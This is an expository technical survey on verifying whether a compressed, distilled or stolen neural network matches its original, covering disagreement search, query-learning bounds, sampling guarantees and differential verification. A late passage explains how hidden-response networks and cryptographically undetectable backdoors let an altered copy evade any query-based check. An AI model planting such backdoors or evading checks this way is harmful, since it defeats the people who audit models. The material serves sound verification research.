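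The order of the training examples can greatly affect how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes classifiers that judge whether two shapes match. Five runs of one design started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the training images were batched. Some did well on all three sets of unfamiliar images, while two did much worse on all three.

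Certified local robustness, a property of the space just around the data, varies even more. It is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no small change can alter the answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that its standard deviation over ten seeds was 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for accuracy in an earlier study of 50 ImageNet classifiers. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

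Independently trained models also disagree on natural data. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that two networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagreed on about as many test images as each got wrong. The match is approximate. For example, the Fashion-MNIST models got about 10% of test images wrong and disagreed on 6.6%. The paper also proves that the two rates are equal on average if the networks' combined probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The two rates were also similar on many kinds of unfamiliar images, though not all.

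The meaning of a disagreement on noise therefore depends on how the copy was made. A distilled or stolen copy went through its own training, so disagreement on noise is expected even if the copying went well. A quantized or re-hosted copy takes its weights from the original, including those that determine its outputs on noise, so it should agree with the original on noise far more often than two separately trained models agree with each other. If it disagrees with the original about as often as two such models disagree, the tester has reason to suspect that it is a different model.

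### Questions that people could not answer

Researchers studying learning from queries encountered unnatural inputs long before anyone compared neural networks this way. In a membership query, the learner requests the label of an input it has chosen or made up. Eric Baum devised an algorithm that uses such queries to find the boundary between two classes. It starts with one example of each class, queries the label of the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the interval in which the label changes.

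In 1992, Baum and Kevin Lang tried a version of this on handwritten digits, with people supplying the answers. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) reports that they expected people to make mistakes if images flashed up one after another, so they let each person scan through the images between, say, a 5 and a 7 and click on one at the edge of recognizability. This method did worse than three standard methods that learned from additional examples, and worse than a baseline that drew the boundary midway between the two starting images without asking any questions. It beat only a randomly tilted boundary. Baum and Lang suggested that finding the boundary between two digits was beyond human competence.

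Many researchers took this to mean that membership queries are useless in practice. Bary disagrees, because scanning for the edge between two digits is an odd task and other kinds of questions might suit people better. Bary also points out that the algorithm made no use of further examples, which its competitors had.

Queries had worked much better when a machine answered them. In the tests in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, an earlier paper by Baum and Lang, a learner tried to reproduce a target network, which labeled any input the learner sent. With queries, the learner could learn far more complicated functions than the theory had covered. Ordinary training on random examples got stuck at 90% accuracy on the larger targets, even after 150 hours of computing.

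Disagreement search resembles those earlier tests. An image halfway between a 5 and a 7 has no correct label, but the original model still assigns it one. If the original outputs 5 and the copy outputs 7, the copy doesn't match, whatever the image shows. The tester needs a correct label only to decide which model is wrong. Golan and colleagues needed people to judge their synthesized digits because they were asking which network is most like a person, but checking a copy doesn't require human judgments.

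Forbidding synthesized inputs altogether would make some disagreements much harder to find. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, explain why with points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of the points from all the others, so a learner who may ask only about the given points could have to ask about every one to find the exception. If the learner can make up new points, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, roughly multiplied by the number of dimensions. Similarly, a tester limited to a fixed set of photographs may have to try every one if the copy differs from the original on just one of them.

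Local membership queries let a learner ask only about inputs close to real examples. Awasthi and colleagues proposed them in *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012). For inputs made of n yes-or-no features, a query is r-local if it differs from some example in at most r features. This is a compromise between limiting the learner to the examples (r = 0) and letting it ask about any input (r = n). With 1,000 examples of 100 features each, 1-local queries cover at most 101,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs.

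Even one-local queries let a learner efficiently work out a parity function (whether an even or odd number of certain features are on) when some labels are wrong. Awasthi and colleagues also showed, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that each increase in r makes the learner more powerful. But they point out that most earlier algorithms with membership queries relied on inputs far from any example, so the restriction to local queries rules those algorithms out.

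Many disagreement searches make a similar compromise by starting from a real image and limiting or penalizing the changes, as DAEGEN does. But an input close to a real image isn't necessarily natural. The adversarial Fashion-MNIST images were close to real ones, yet the models agreed far less often on them than on the test images.

### How many generated tests make sense?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image doesn't have to look realistic, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may still show a dog. They had 220 people judge images from five programs designed to make a classifier fail. The programs attacked one classifier at a time, so the study measures what kinds of images such programs make but not how often two models disagree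 on them.

People could label 96% of the generated handwritten digits and about 81% of the house numbers, but the label had often changed. The programs start from an image with a known label and assume that their edits preserve it. Among the house numbers that people could label, only 38% on average kept their starting label. People could label 90% of the house numbers produced by a program called Sinvad, but only 9% of those still showed the starting digit. These changes would make a test of accuracy unreliable, because a model could be marked wrong for labelling the new image correctly. They don't matter when comparing a copy with its original, because the tester checks the copy's answer against the original's answer to the same changed image.

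Asking people about every image is slow, so testers often filter images automatically. A common filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. It rejects images that it rebuilds badly, because they are probably unlike its training data. Riccio and Tonella found that two such filters accepted 84% of the generated images and matched human judgments 78% of the time. Despite that average, the filters made large errors in both directions, as these results for one of them, SelfOracle, show.

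| Generated images | Valid according to people | Accepted by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 81% | 35% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 61% | 1% |
| Sinvad, photographs | 60% | 100% |

The percentages for people leave out images on which the two judges disagreed, which leaves only ten of Sinvad's photographs. The filter rejected many legible digits because their backgrounds, unlike those in the training data, were not completely black. It accepted photographs that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts because it could rebuild the textures.

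An earlier study, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021), reported worse results. It used an autoencoder to judge the output of three test generators and found 42% of the tests invalid on average, including every test from one generator, DeepConcolic. The rate depended heavily on the type of change. For digits, covering part of the image gave more than 90% invalid tests, while adding small black patches gave less than 1%. But Riccio and Tonella later compared this filter's judgments with people's, and on DeepXplore's digits the two matched for only 11% of the images. The 42% measures how many tests differ from the training data, and it probably overstates how many a person could not recognize.

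Dola and colleagues also built the filter into the search by adding a term to DeepXplore's objective that rises with the probability the autoencoder assigns to the image. Every test then passed the filter, and the search produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers as before. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. They used the same filter to guide the search and to evaluate its results, so these gains depend on how accurately the filter identifies valid images.

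### What a generator leaves out

In *Differencing Neural Networks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer avoid noise because, they argue, it is unlikely to turn up in practice, even though it may well make two versions of a network differ. They take their inputs from a generative adversarial network, as DiffGAN does. One of their methods draws random images from a trained generator and checks whether the two versions label them differently. The other trains the generator with an extra penalty for images on which the versions agree, so it learns to produce images on which they disagree.

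Both methods are limited because the tester sees only what the generator can make. A generator trained on white digits on black backgrounds will rarely if ever draw a digit on a gray background, although people can read such digits and a user might photograph one. If the copy differs from the original only on gray backgrounds, this search will find nothing. An automatic filter causes the same problem when it rejects readable inputs. SelfOracle rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's digits, and people could read most of the rejected ones.

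Searches that edit real images have a different weakness. Riccio and Tonella explain that small edits may never move far from the starting images, so other valid regions go untested. Generators can produce images much further from the dataset, but how well they do so depends on their training data. A tester could run both kinds of search, since they are likely to miss different inputs.

Dola and colleagues later proposed Input Distribution Coverage, which measures how much of the valid input space a set of tests covers. As *TEASMA* (2023) describes it, an autoencoder represents each image as a short list of features, the measure divides the range of each feature into sections, and the score depends on how many combinations of sections the tests reach. But *TEASMA* also notes that this works only for inputs that follow the distribution of the autoencoder's training data. A set of tests could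 therefore get a perfect score without including any gray backgrounds.

### Why neuron coverage does not solve this

Neuron coverage, which DeepXplore is designed to increase, seemed to measure how thoroughly a model had been tested without requiring a model of the data. Faulty behavior might go unnoticed if it depends on a neuron that no test activates, just as a bug might go unnoticed in a line of code that no test runs.

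In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this idea on eight networks. They took two standard methods for making adversarial images and added a term that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons, which raises coverage. They generated 2,095 sets of tests, with more than 200,000 images in all, and checked whether higher coverage went with better tests.

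Higher coverage was rarely linked strongly to fooling the network or to more natural images. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Only one of 64 results linked higher coverage strongly to more natural images, while 44 linked it to less natural ones. Higher coverage also tended to concentrate the network's answers in a few classes. When Harel-Canada and colleagues gave the coverage term no weight, 65% of the images fooled the network on average. That share fell to 53% with the smallest nonzero weight they tried and to 35% with the largest.

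Part of that drop may come from giving the search two competing goals, and Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they report correlations and do not claim that coverage is useless. Still, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated a separate study on more data and larger models and confirmed that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than searches that follow gradients. They also found that networks retrained on tests that raised coverage were about as good as networks retrained on tests that didn't.

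Dola and colleagues explain that ordinary programs usually check their input and reject invalid data before it reaches the main code. A neural network has no such check, and an invalid image activates many of the same neurons as a valid one, and sometimes additional ones. In 72% of their comparisons, invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as valid tests. For one small digit classifier, adding invalid tests raised coverage from 69% to 81%. A search that rewards coverage may therefore favor invalid inputs.

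Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tried to repair the measure by looking at how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed instead of counting single neurons. They report that searches guided by the new measure find more errors and more varied ones. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested the new measure and several others on language models. The measures usually rose when a set of tests became more diverse, but they were almost useless for recognizing inputs that cause errors. Those inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise.

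Coverage has another weakness for comparing a copy with its original. It records which neurons were active in one model, and a neuron can be active in both models even when they give the same answer. To find varied disagreements, it makes more sense to reward that variety directly, as DiffGAN does.

### When an unnatural witness matters

Unnatural witnesses matter when a model may be attacked, because attackers will send such inputs if it gets them what they want. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a thief preparing an attack cares about fidelity on altered images in particular. Riccio and Tonella say that images with altered pixels are more useful for testing security than for testing everyday performance, since cameras rarely produce them.

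Defenders have the same interest. Suppose a company has tested the original against adversarial images and then deploys a distilled copy. Even if the two agree on almost all ordinary photographs, the company can't assume that the copy will resist the same attacks. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, separately trained models agreed on only about two thirds of the adversarial images. A witness that looks like a damaged photograph is therefore relevant to this company.

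Ordinary users can also submit stranger inputs than those in a test set. They hold the camera upside down, upload the wrong file, or paste half a page of computer output into a chat window. A generator trained on tidy examples is unlikely to produce all of these. So which inputs count as natural depends on who has access to the model, and this can change after deployment.

If the only question is whether the copy differs at all from the original, the input doesn't need to resemble real data. A disagreement on an image of static is as conclusive as one on a photo of a cat. Unnatural inputs can even work better because the tester is free to pick whatever is most sensitive to a change, which is why some testers send meaningless prompts to hosted language models. A customer who was promised the original weights can act on such a disagreement after ruling out server noise and rounding. A customer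 who was promised only similar answers to ordinary questions would need to know how often the two models disagree on those questions, and a single disagreement can't show that, even on a natural input.

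## What can be concluded when the search finds nothing?

Whether a search that finds no disagreement shows that the copy matches the original depends on how the tester chose the inputs and what they already know about the copy. The theory of learning from queries gives exact answers for simple functions, and much of it also applies to neural networks.

### Two kinds of question

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner who has to identify an unknown set, such as all the images a model labels "cat", by asking questions about it. A membership query asks whether one chosen item belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the set. If the description is wrong, the reply includes a counterexample, which is an item that the description wrongly includes or leaves out.

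Angluin illustrates this with poker. The unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner picks two hands and asks whether the first wins. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose "all pairs in which the first hand has two or three cards of equal value". A counterexample would be a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which fits the description even though the first hand loses.

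Someone checking a copy wants to know whether it computes the same function as the original and, if it doesn't, to see a counterexample, meaning an input on which the two differ. This is an equivalence query, and usually nobody can answer it directly. The tester can only run both models on chosen inputs, which amounts to making membership queries. A disagreement search therefore tries to answer an equivalence query using membership queries, and this can take an enormous number of them.

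### One odd string among 2^n

Suppose the inputs are strings of n bits, and the copy matches the original on every string except one. The tester knows there is exactly one exception but not where it is. Angluin proves that finding it can take 2^n − 1 membership queries.

In the proof, an adversary operates the copy and has not yet decided which string will be the exception. The adversary keeps a list of the strings that could still be the exception, starting with all 2^n. Whenever the tester queries a string, the adversary gives the original's answer and crosses that string off the list. Every string still on the list fits all the answers so far, so if the tester names one while two or more remain, the adversary can make another the exception, and the tester is wrong. Each query removes at most one string, so getting down to a single string takes at least 2^n − 1 queries.

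That is 7 queries with 3 bits, about a million with 20, and about 18 quintillion with 64. The adversary's answers always fit some actual copy, so for any search that follows fixed rules, there is a copy that would have given exactly these answers. A tester who tries the strings in random order will find the exception after about half of them on average, which helps little when there are 2^64.

A tester usually doesn't know whether the copy has an exception. Even after finding no disagreement on 2^n − 1 strings, the tester has to query the last one to be sure that the copy matches the original. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, prove that all 2^n queries are needed to distinguish a function with no exceptions from a set of rival functions that each have one.

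A single equivalence query would show whether the copy matches the original. The tester would propose that the two are equal, and the reply would be either "yes" or an input on which they disagree.

### What random draws guarantee

Angluin also shows how to replace an equivalence query with random sampling, at the price of a weaker conclusion. Suppose the tester can draw inputs at random from some distribution, such as the requests that users send. Let r be the disagreement rate, the probability that the two models differ on one such draw. (It equals one minus the fidelity.)

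If r is greater than ε, a single draw misses every disagreement with probability less than 1 − ε. The probability that q independent draws all miss is then less than

(1 − ε)^q ≤ e^(−εq)

and the right-hand side is at most δ when

q ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 100 × 3.0, or 300 draws. If the models agree on all 300, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 1% of inputs from that distribution. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the models, the number of possible inputs, or where the disagreements are.

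The 95% means that a copy with a disagreement rate above 1% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular copy is good, which also depends on how common bad copies are. Reaching 99.9% confidence for the same 1% rate takes only 691 draws. Ruling out a disagreement rate above one in a million takes many more, about 3 million at 95% confidence.

The test does catch ordinary compression damage. A copy with a disagreement rate of 3.2%, like the 4-bit one that Blagojevich and Sunderland studied, would show no disagreements in 300 random draws only about once in 17,000 tries.

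The bound covers only one test and requires independent draws, with their number fixed in advance. Angluin's learner proposes one hypothesis after another, and each could pass by luck, so she adds up the probabilities. One way to keep the total below δ is to allow the first test a failure probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on. The i-th test then needs (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) draws, which for the values above is 369 for the first test and 993 for the tenth. A developer who repairs a copy after each failed test and retests it should follow a schedule like this, with fresh draws each time.

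If all 64-bit strings are equally likely, the disagreement rate is about one in 18 quintillion, so 300 draws will almost certainly miss the single odd string. The tester's conclusion that the rate is at most 1% is still correct, but it is much weaker than a claim of functional equivalence.

### Why a search does not earn the same bound

The derivation relies on each input having a chance greater than ε of exposing a disagreement whenever the disagreement rate is above ε. This is true of random draws by the definition of the rate, but it may not be true of an input that a search has constructed. The chance for such an input may be far higher, which is the reason for searching, or it may be zero. Suppose DiffChaser tries 300,000 inputs near the decision boundaries and the models agree on all of them. Putting q = 300,000 into the formula would give a disagreement rate below 0.001%, but this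 number would be meaningless because the tester still knows nothing about inputs on which both models are confident.

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. If they find no vulnerability, they have to decide whether to stop. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses the Good-Turing estimator to quantify the remaining risk. In its simplest form, this estimator divides the number of behaviors seen exactly once by the number of inputs. If 1,000 inputs have produced five such behaviors, the next input has about a 0.5% chance of producing a new behavior. A first vulnerability would be a new behavior, so the chance that the next input reveals one should be no higher than that.

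However, this reasoning assumes that the fuzzer always draws inputs the same way, and many fuzzers adapt to what they have already found. Böhme and Liyanage point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that, with such fuzzers, the probability of discovering a particular error rises during the campaign. They write that an engineer who stops once the usual estimate falls below the acceptable risk is "vastly misled" and might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer. They propose estimators that correct for this adaptive bias.

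Even a corrected estimate would cover only what the search would find if it continued, while a buyer of a copied model wants to know how often the copy will disagree with the original in use. Testing on random images from a fixed generator, such as the one Shriver and colleagues used, does give the sampling bound, but only for the distribution of images that the generator produces. A tester who can run 10,000 queries could use 300 of them for random draws from real use and the rest for the search. The draws would then bound the disagreement rate, and the search might find a disagreement too rare to show up in the draws.

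A search that finds nothing can be evidence that a copy is close to its original if the same method has a good record of finding disagreements in similar copies. DFLARE found disagreements in all 21 pairs it was tested on. If it found none for another copy made in the same way, that copy would probably be closer to its original than the other 21 were to theirs, but this result couldn't be used to calculate how often the two disagree.

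### The same difference in two places

Two very simple models show what a search can miss. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The original answers yes above 0.5 and the copy answers yes above 0.501, so they disagree on one input in a thousand.

The tester searches by bisection, as Baum's algorithm does. If both models answer yes, the tester keeps the lower half of the interval, and if both answer no, the upper half. Both answer no at the first query, 0.5, and yes at the second, 0.75. The following queries, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each halve the distance to 0.5. Both models still answer yes at the ninth query, 0.501953125, but at the tenth, 0.5009765625, the original answers yes and the copy answers no. Random draws would take 1,000 queries on average to find a disagreement, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

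Suppose the copy has the correct threshold of 0.5 but wrongly answers no between 0.800 and 0.801. The disagreement rate is again one in a thousand. Bisection starts with 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, as before, and never goes above 0.75, so it will never find a disagreement, however long the tester continues. Random draws still take 1,000 queries on average to find one, because their chance of finding it doesn't depend on where it is.

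If the tester knows that the copy has a single threshold and no gaps, twenty bisection queries without a disagreement prove that the threshold lies within a millionth of 0.5. The disagreement rate is then certain to be below one in a million, whereas random sampling would need 3 million draws to support the same claim with 95% confidence. This advantage depends entirely on knowing what kind of function the copy is. If the copy has a gap at 0.8, the tester's assumption is false, and the tester cannot detect this from the twenty answers.

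### Verifying a function of a known kind

A tester who has the original can use even fewer queries than bisection, which works without knowing the original's threshold. If the copy has a single threshold, the tester can query it at 0.5 and 0.500001. If the copy answers no and then yes, its threshold lies between those values, so two queries have located it about as precisely as twenty did with bisection.

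Goldman and Kearns study this kind of shortcut as a problem for a teacher. The teacher knows the target function and picks examples with their labels. The learner knows only that the target belongs to some class C of functions. The teacher has succeeded when the examples rule out every other member of the class, so that any learner who respects the examples must arrive at the target. The teaching dimension of C is the number of examples that the hardest target requires:

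TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest list of inputs on which no other member of C gives the same outputs as c)

A tester who has the original is in the position of a teacher, who knows the target function and picks a list of inputs that distinguishes it from every other function in a class C. If the copy belongs to C and matches the original on that list, it matches on every input. The teaching dimension of C is therefore the number of queries needed, in the worst case, to verify a known original in C. For thresholds on a finite grid of numbers, it is 2.

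For functions with at most one exception among the strings of n bits, the teaching dimension is 2^n, because confirming that a function has no exceptions requires querying every string. No class of the same size can have a higher teaching dimension, since one well-chosen input is always enough to rule out each rival. Goldman and Kearns show that removing only the function without exceptions reduces the teaching dimension to 1. If the tester knows that the copy has exactly one exception and expects it at a particular string, one query to that string confirms it.

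Verification never takes more queries than learning. If a procedure can identify any member of a class by making queries, its queries to the original must rule out every other member, so the same queries can check whether a copy from the class matches the original. In *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*, Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues use verification as a step in learning. Their learner isn't given the complexity of the target. It starts by assuming that the target is small, finds a candidate, and checks it with "specifying queries", whose answers fit only one member of the whole class. If the candidate fails, the learner doubles the assumed size and starts again. They prove that a class is learnable with a reasonable number of queries in this setting only if every member has a reasonably small set of specifying queries.

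What a tester can conclude from finding no disagreements therefore depends on how large a class of possible copies the tester allows for. In the example with numbers between 0 and 1, two queries are enough if the copy can only have a shifted threshold. If it may also have a gap at least 0.001 wide, the tester needs about 1,000 evenly spaced queries so that no gap can fit between them. If the gap may have any width, no finite number of queries is enough.

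Goldman and Kearns suggest relaxing the goal, so that the examples need only rule out functions not close to the target. They compare this to the work of Romanik and Smith, who studied when a finite set of test points can guarantee that a geometric object is close to the intended one. A guarantee of closeness would often be good enough for someone buying a compressed model.

### Choosing only from real inputs

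So far the tester could query any input. A tester who wants only natural inputs has to choose from a pool of real ones, and *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced the star number, which measures how much this choice can help. Suppose that, for some original and some set of inputs, each input has a rival in the class that differs from the original on that input and agrees with it on the rest of the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. A tester limited to the inputs in such a set has to query every one, because skipping one would leave its rival undetected.

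For thresholds, the star number is 2. Of any three points, at least two lie on the same side of the original's threshold, and a rival that changes the answer on the farther one must also change it on the nearer one. Intervals are functions that answer yes between two numbers and no elsewhere. Their star number is infinite, since an interval can be narrow enough to contain any one point without its neighbors. If every interval must be at least w wide, the star number is about 2/w, or roughly 2,000 for a width of 0.001. This is twice the 1,000 evenly spaced queries above because an interval can still contain one point without its neighbors when the points are only half a width apart, as they are in the worst pool.

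The star number also determines how fast someone can learn an unknown function by choosing which inputs from a pool to have labeled. Hanneke and Yang prove that if the star number is finite, the number of labels needed grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error rate. If it is infinite, the worst case takes on the order of 1/ε labels, about as many as with random examples. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε by 100.

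The connection is even closer for a tester who has the original. Hanneke and Yang show that the teaching dimension for the worst pool of m inputs is the smaller of m and the star number. When the star number is infinite, a tester may have to run both models on the entire pool, whatever order they choose.

### When made-up inputs help

Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, ask which classes become easier to learn when the learner can make up new inputs. One such class is straight-line boundaries, which have an infinite star number for the reason Black and colleagues illustrated with points on a circle. When the learner can make up inputs, the number of queries needed for this class again grows only with log(1/ε).

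Wang and Dughmi give a method for points in a plane. If a function with a straight boundary gives two points the same label, it gives that label to every point on the line segment between them. The learner therefore queries points such as the corners of a square around the data, and when three corners get the same label, every data point in the triangle between them must have that label. If the center of the square is well chosen, the learner can determine the labels of at least a twelfth of the remaining points with at most seven queries. At that rate, fewer than 1,700 queries are enough for a billion points. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) handles flat boundaries through the origin in d dimensions by splitting the problem into d − 1 problems in a plane. Its method needs on the order of d · log(1/ε) queries,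 and it still works if each answer has a fixed chance below one half of being wrong.

Synthesized inputs don't help with intervals, because a "no" at one point shows only that the interval doesn't include that point. The interval could still lie between that point and the next one queried. The copy with a gap at 0.8 is an example. Whether synthesized inputs help therefore depends on whether an answer at one point restricts the answers elsewhere.

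Knowing the original also helps more when the tester may synthesize inputs. For a copy with a straight boundary in the unit square, Wang and Dughmi's bound implies that eight queries are enough to confirm a match on any finite set of points. They also construct a class in which two queries verify any known member, while a learner who doesn't know the member needs on the order of 1/ε queries. Each function in the class outputs yes below a boundary that is flat except for one triangular bump. Every function has its own baseline height, but many share the same bump position. To verify a known function, the tester queries one point just below its baseline and one just above. If the copy outputs yes and then no, its baseline identifies it as that function, so its bump must match too. A learner who doesn't know the function and has to find the bump can do little better than try the positions one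 by one.

Nobody has yet characterized which classes of functions are easy to learn with synthesized inputs. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that they are the classes in which some constant number of queries always rules out at least half of the remaining functions. This property guarantees fast learning, but they leave open whether fast learning always requires it. They prove that it does when the number of queries stays within a constant of the theoretical minimum, but they also give finite examples in which progress starts slowly. One example, with 20 groups of about a million functions each, takes at most 40 queries to solve, but at least 10 of them are needed to rule out the first half of the functions.

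Synthesized inputs can't entirely replace real ones. Wang and Dughmi note that without samples from the real distribution, or some other knowledge of it, all the inputs that matter could lie where the learner hasn't queried. Suppose a tester establishes that the copy's threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.501. The models disagree on at most one in a thousand real inputs if those inputs are spread evenly, but they could disagree on every real input if all of them fall between 0.5 and 0.501. Wang and Dughmi's method for straight boundaries therefore first draws a sample of unlabeled real inputs, then uses synthesized queries to work out all their labels.

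With enough real inputs, a tester may not need to make any up. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) considers flat boundaries through the origin, for which only the direction of an input matters. A learner who picks from real inputs needs almost as few labels as one who makes up inputs, provided that the data satisfy two conditions. Some data must lie in or directly opposite every range of directions, and no flat surface through the origin may hold a positive share of the data. If either condition fails, the learner who picks from real inputs can need on the order of 1/ε labels rather than log(1/ε), even with unlimited data. The learner may also have to search a huge pool, since the pool in Sharma's method grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Photographs occupy such a thin region of the space of images that they presumably fail the condition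 on directions, so a tester who refuses to synthesize images may need many more labels.

### Small networks with a hidden response

Neural networks can be as hard to check as Angluin's strings. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with their small networks that output zero almost everywhere. Reconstructing a two-layer network with 3k hidden neurons can take about p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input feature can take, even if every query returns the logits. An ordinary pixel can take 256 values, so with k = 4, a network with 12 hidden neurons can require 256^4 queries, or about 4.3 billion.

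Their construction uses three neurons for each of k pixels. For a pixel with brightness x and a narrow range from a to b with midpoint m, the three neurons together compute

T(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − b) − 2 · max(0, x − m)

This is zero outside the range and rises to a peak at m. Suppose the range contains only one of the 256 brightness levels, and the network scales the peak to a height of 1. For four pixels, the network then outputs

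max(0, T1 + T2 + T3 + T4 − 3)

If all four pixels have the right brightness, the sum is 4 and the output is 1. If any pixel is wrong, the sum is at most 3 and the output is 0. Each query that returns 0 rules out one combination of four brightness levels. Four 8-bit pixels have 2^32 possible combinations, the same 4.3 billion, so this is Angluin's problem implemented as a neural network.

At 1,000 queries per second, trying every combination would take about 50 days. With eight pixels, it would take more than 500 million years. None of the search methods described earlier would help much if the copy were made by adding such a network to the original. The two models' outputs are identical on inputs without the hidden combination, so neither gradients nor random mutations can guide the search towards it. Someone with the weights could easily spot these 12 neurons, although comparing two networks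 from their weights is NP-hard in general.

Compression is unlikely to produce a difference like this by accident, because rounding changes nearly all of a network's weights a little and so affects its outputs on many inputs. The theorem matters more when someone may have altered the copy on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a person can alter a copy of any model so that no efficient search that only queries the two models will find an input on which they differ, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The sampling bound still holds for such a copy, so if 300 random requests produce no disagreement, the disagreement rate in ordinary use is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But whoever altered the copy can choose to send it only inputs on which the models differ.

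## Can a mathematical proof replace the search?

A tester who sees only outputs can rarely answer an equivalence query, but one who has both models' weights can try to answer it with a mathematical proof. In equivalence verification, a program called a verifier takes the two networks, a region of inputs and a definition of agreement. Unless it runs out of time, it returns either a proof that the networks agree on every input in the region or a witness on which they differ. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a proof covers all the inputs in a region rather than the single input covered by a test. A proof can therefore rule out disagreements too rare for random draws to hit.

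### Two definitions of agreement

Let f1 be the original, f2 the copy and X the region. The networks are ε-equivalent on X if ‖f1(x) − f2(x)‖ < ε for every x in X. The bars usually stand for the largest difference in any single output. The networks are Top-1 equivalent on X if, for every x in X, both give their highest score to the same answer.

Neither property implies the other, because a label can change when the scores barely move and can stay the same when they move a lot.

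### Bounding the difference layer by layer

A verifier can't run the networks on every input in a region, so it calculates the range of values that each neuron could take. Doing this separately for two networks and subtracting the results gives very loose bounds on their difference. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the original multiplies it by 2 while the copy multiplies it by 2.1. Their outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 2.1. Subtracting one range from the other allows any difference from −2.1 to 2, because it pairs outputs from different values of x. Both networks actually receive the same x, so the difference is −0.1·x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.

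Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps track of the difference itself. Let y1 and y2 be the values entering a layer in the original and the copy, with weights w1 and w2. After the multiplication, the difference is

w1·y1 − w2·y2 = w1·(y1 − y2) + (w1 − w2)·y2

plus any difference between the constants that the two layers add. The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds what this layer's changed weights contribute. If compression has changed the weights only a little, the second term is small, which is why *SimCert* (2026) expects tighter bounds from this method for compressed networks.

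ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, complicates the calculation. If a neuron's input is negative in both networks throughout the region, both outputs are zero and the difference disappears. If the input is always positive in both, the difference passes through unchanged. But if the input can have either sign, the verifier has to use straight lines to bound the possible differences, and these bounds also include some differences that never occur. These overestimates accumulate from layer to layer.

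The final bound may therefore exceed ε even though the networks agree. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual remedy in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. The verifier runs the networks on the input where they seem to differ by more than ε. If they don't, it splits the problem in two and calculates new bounds for each part, which are usually tighter. It continues until it has proved every part or found a real violation. Some verifiers split the input region, and others treat a neuron's positive and negative cases separately. Fukuda and colleagues split on whether the difference at a neuron is positive or negative, which solved more problems than splitting on individual neurons. However, they compared one network's outputs on two similar inputs, not the outputs of two networks.

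### When tracking the difference helps

Teuber, Kern, Janzen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built a verifier called VeryDiff that describes ranges as zonotopes. A zonotope writes each value as

c + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + … + gn·en

where c and the g's are fixed numbers and each e can be anything from −1 to 1. Several neurons can share the same e's, so the verifier remembers that they depend on the same input. A linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another, but ReLU requires an extra error term. For an input x between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, x) always lies within 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25·e.

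Sharing the e's isn't enough when the networks use ReLU, because the original and the copy each get their own error term even if they are identical. Subtracting one result from the other then leaves 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2, which allows a difference of up to 0.5 between two networks that never differ. VeryDiff therefore calculates a third zonotope for the difference, which starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with two copies of a small network, where the difference stays at exactly zero through every layer.

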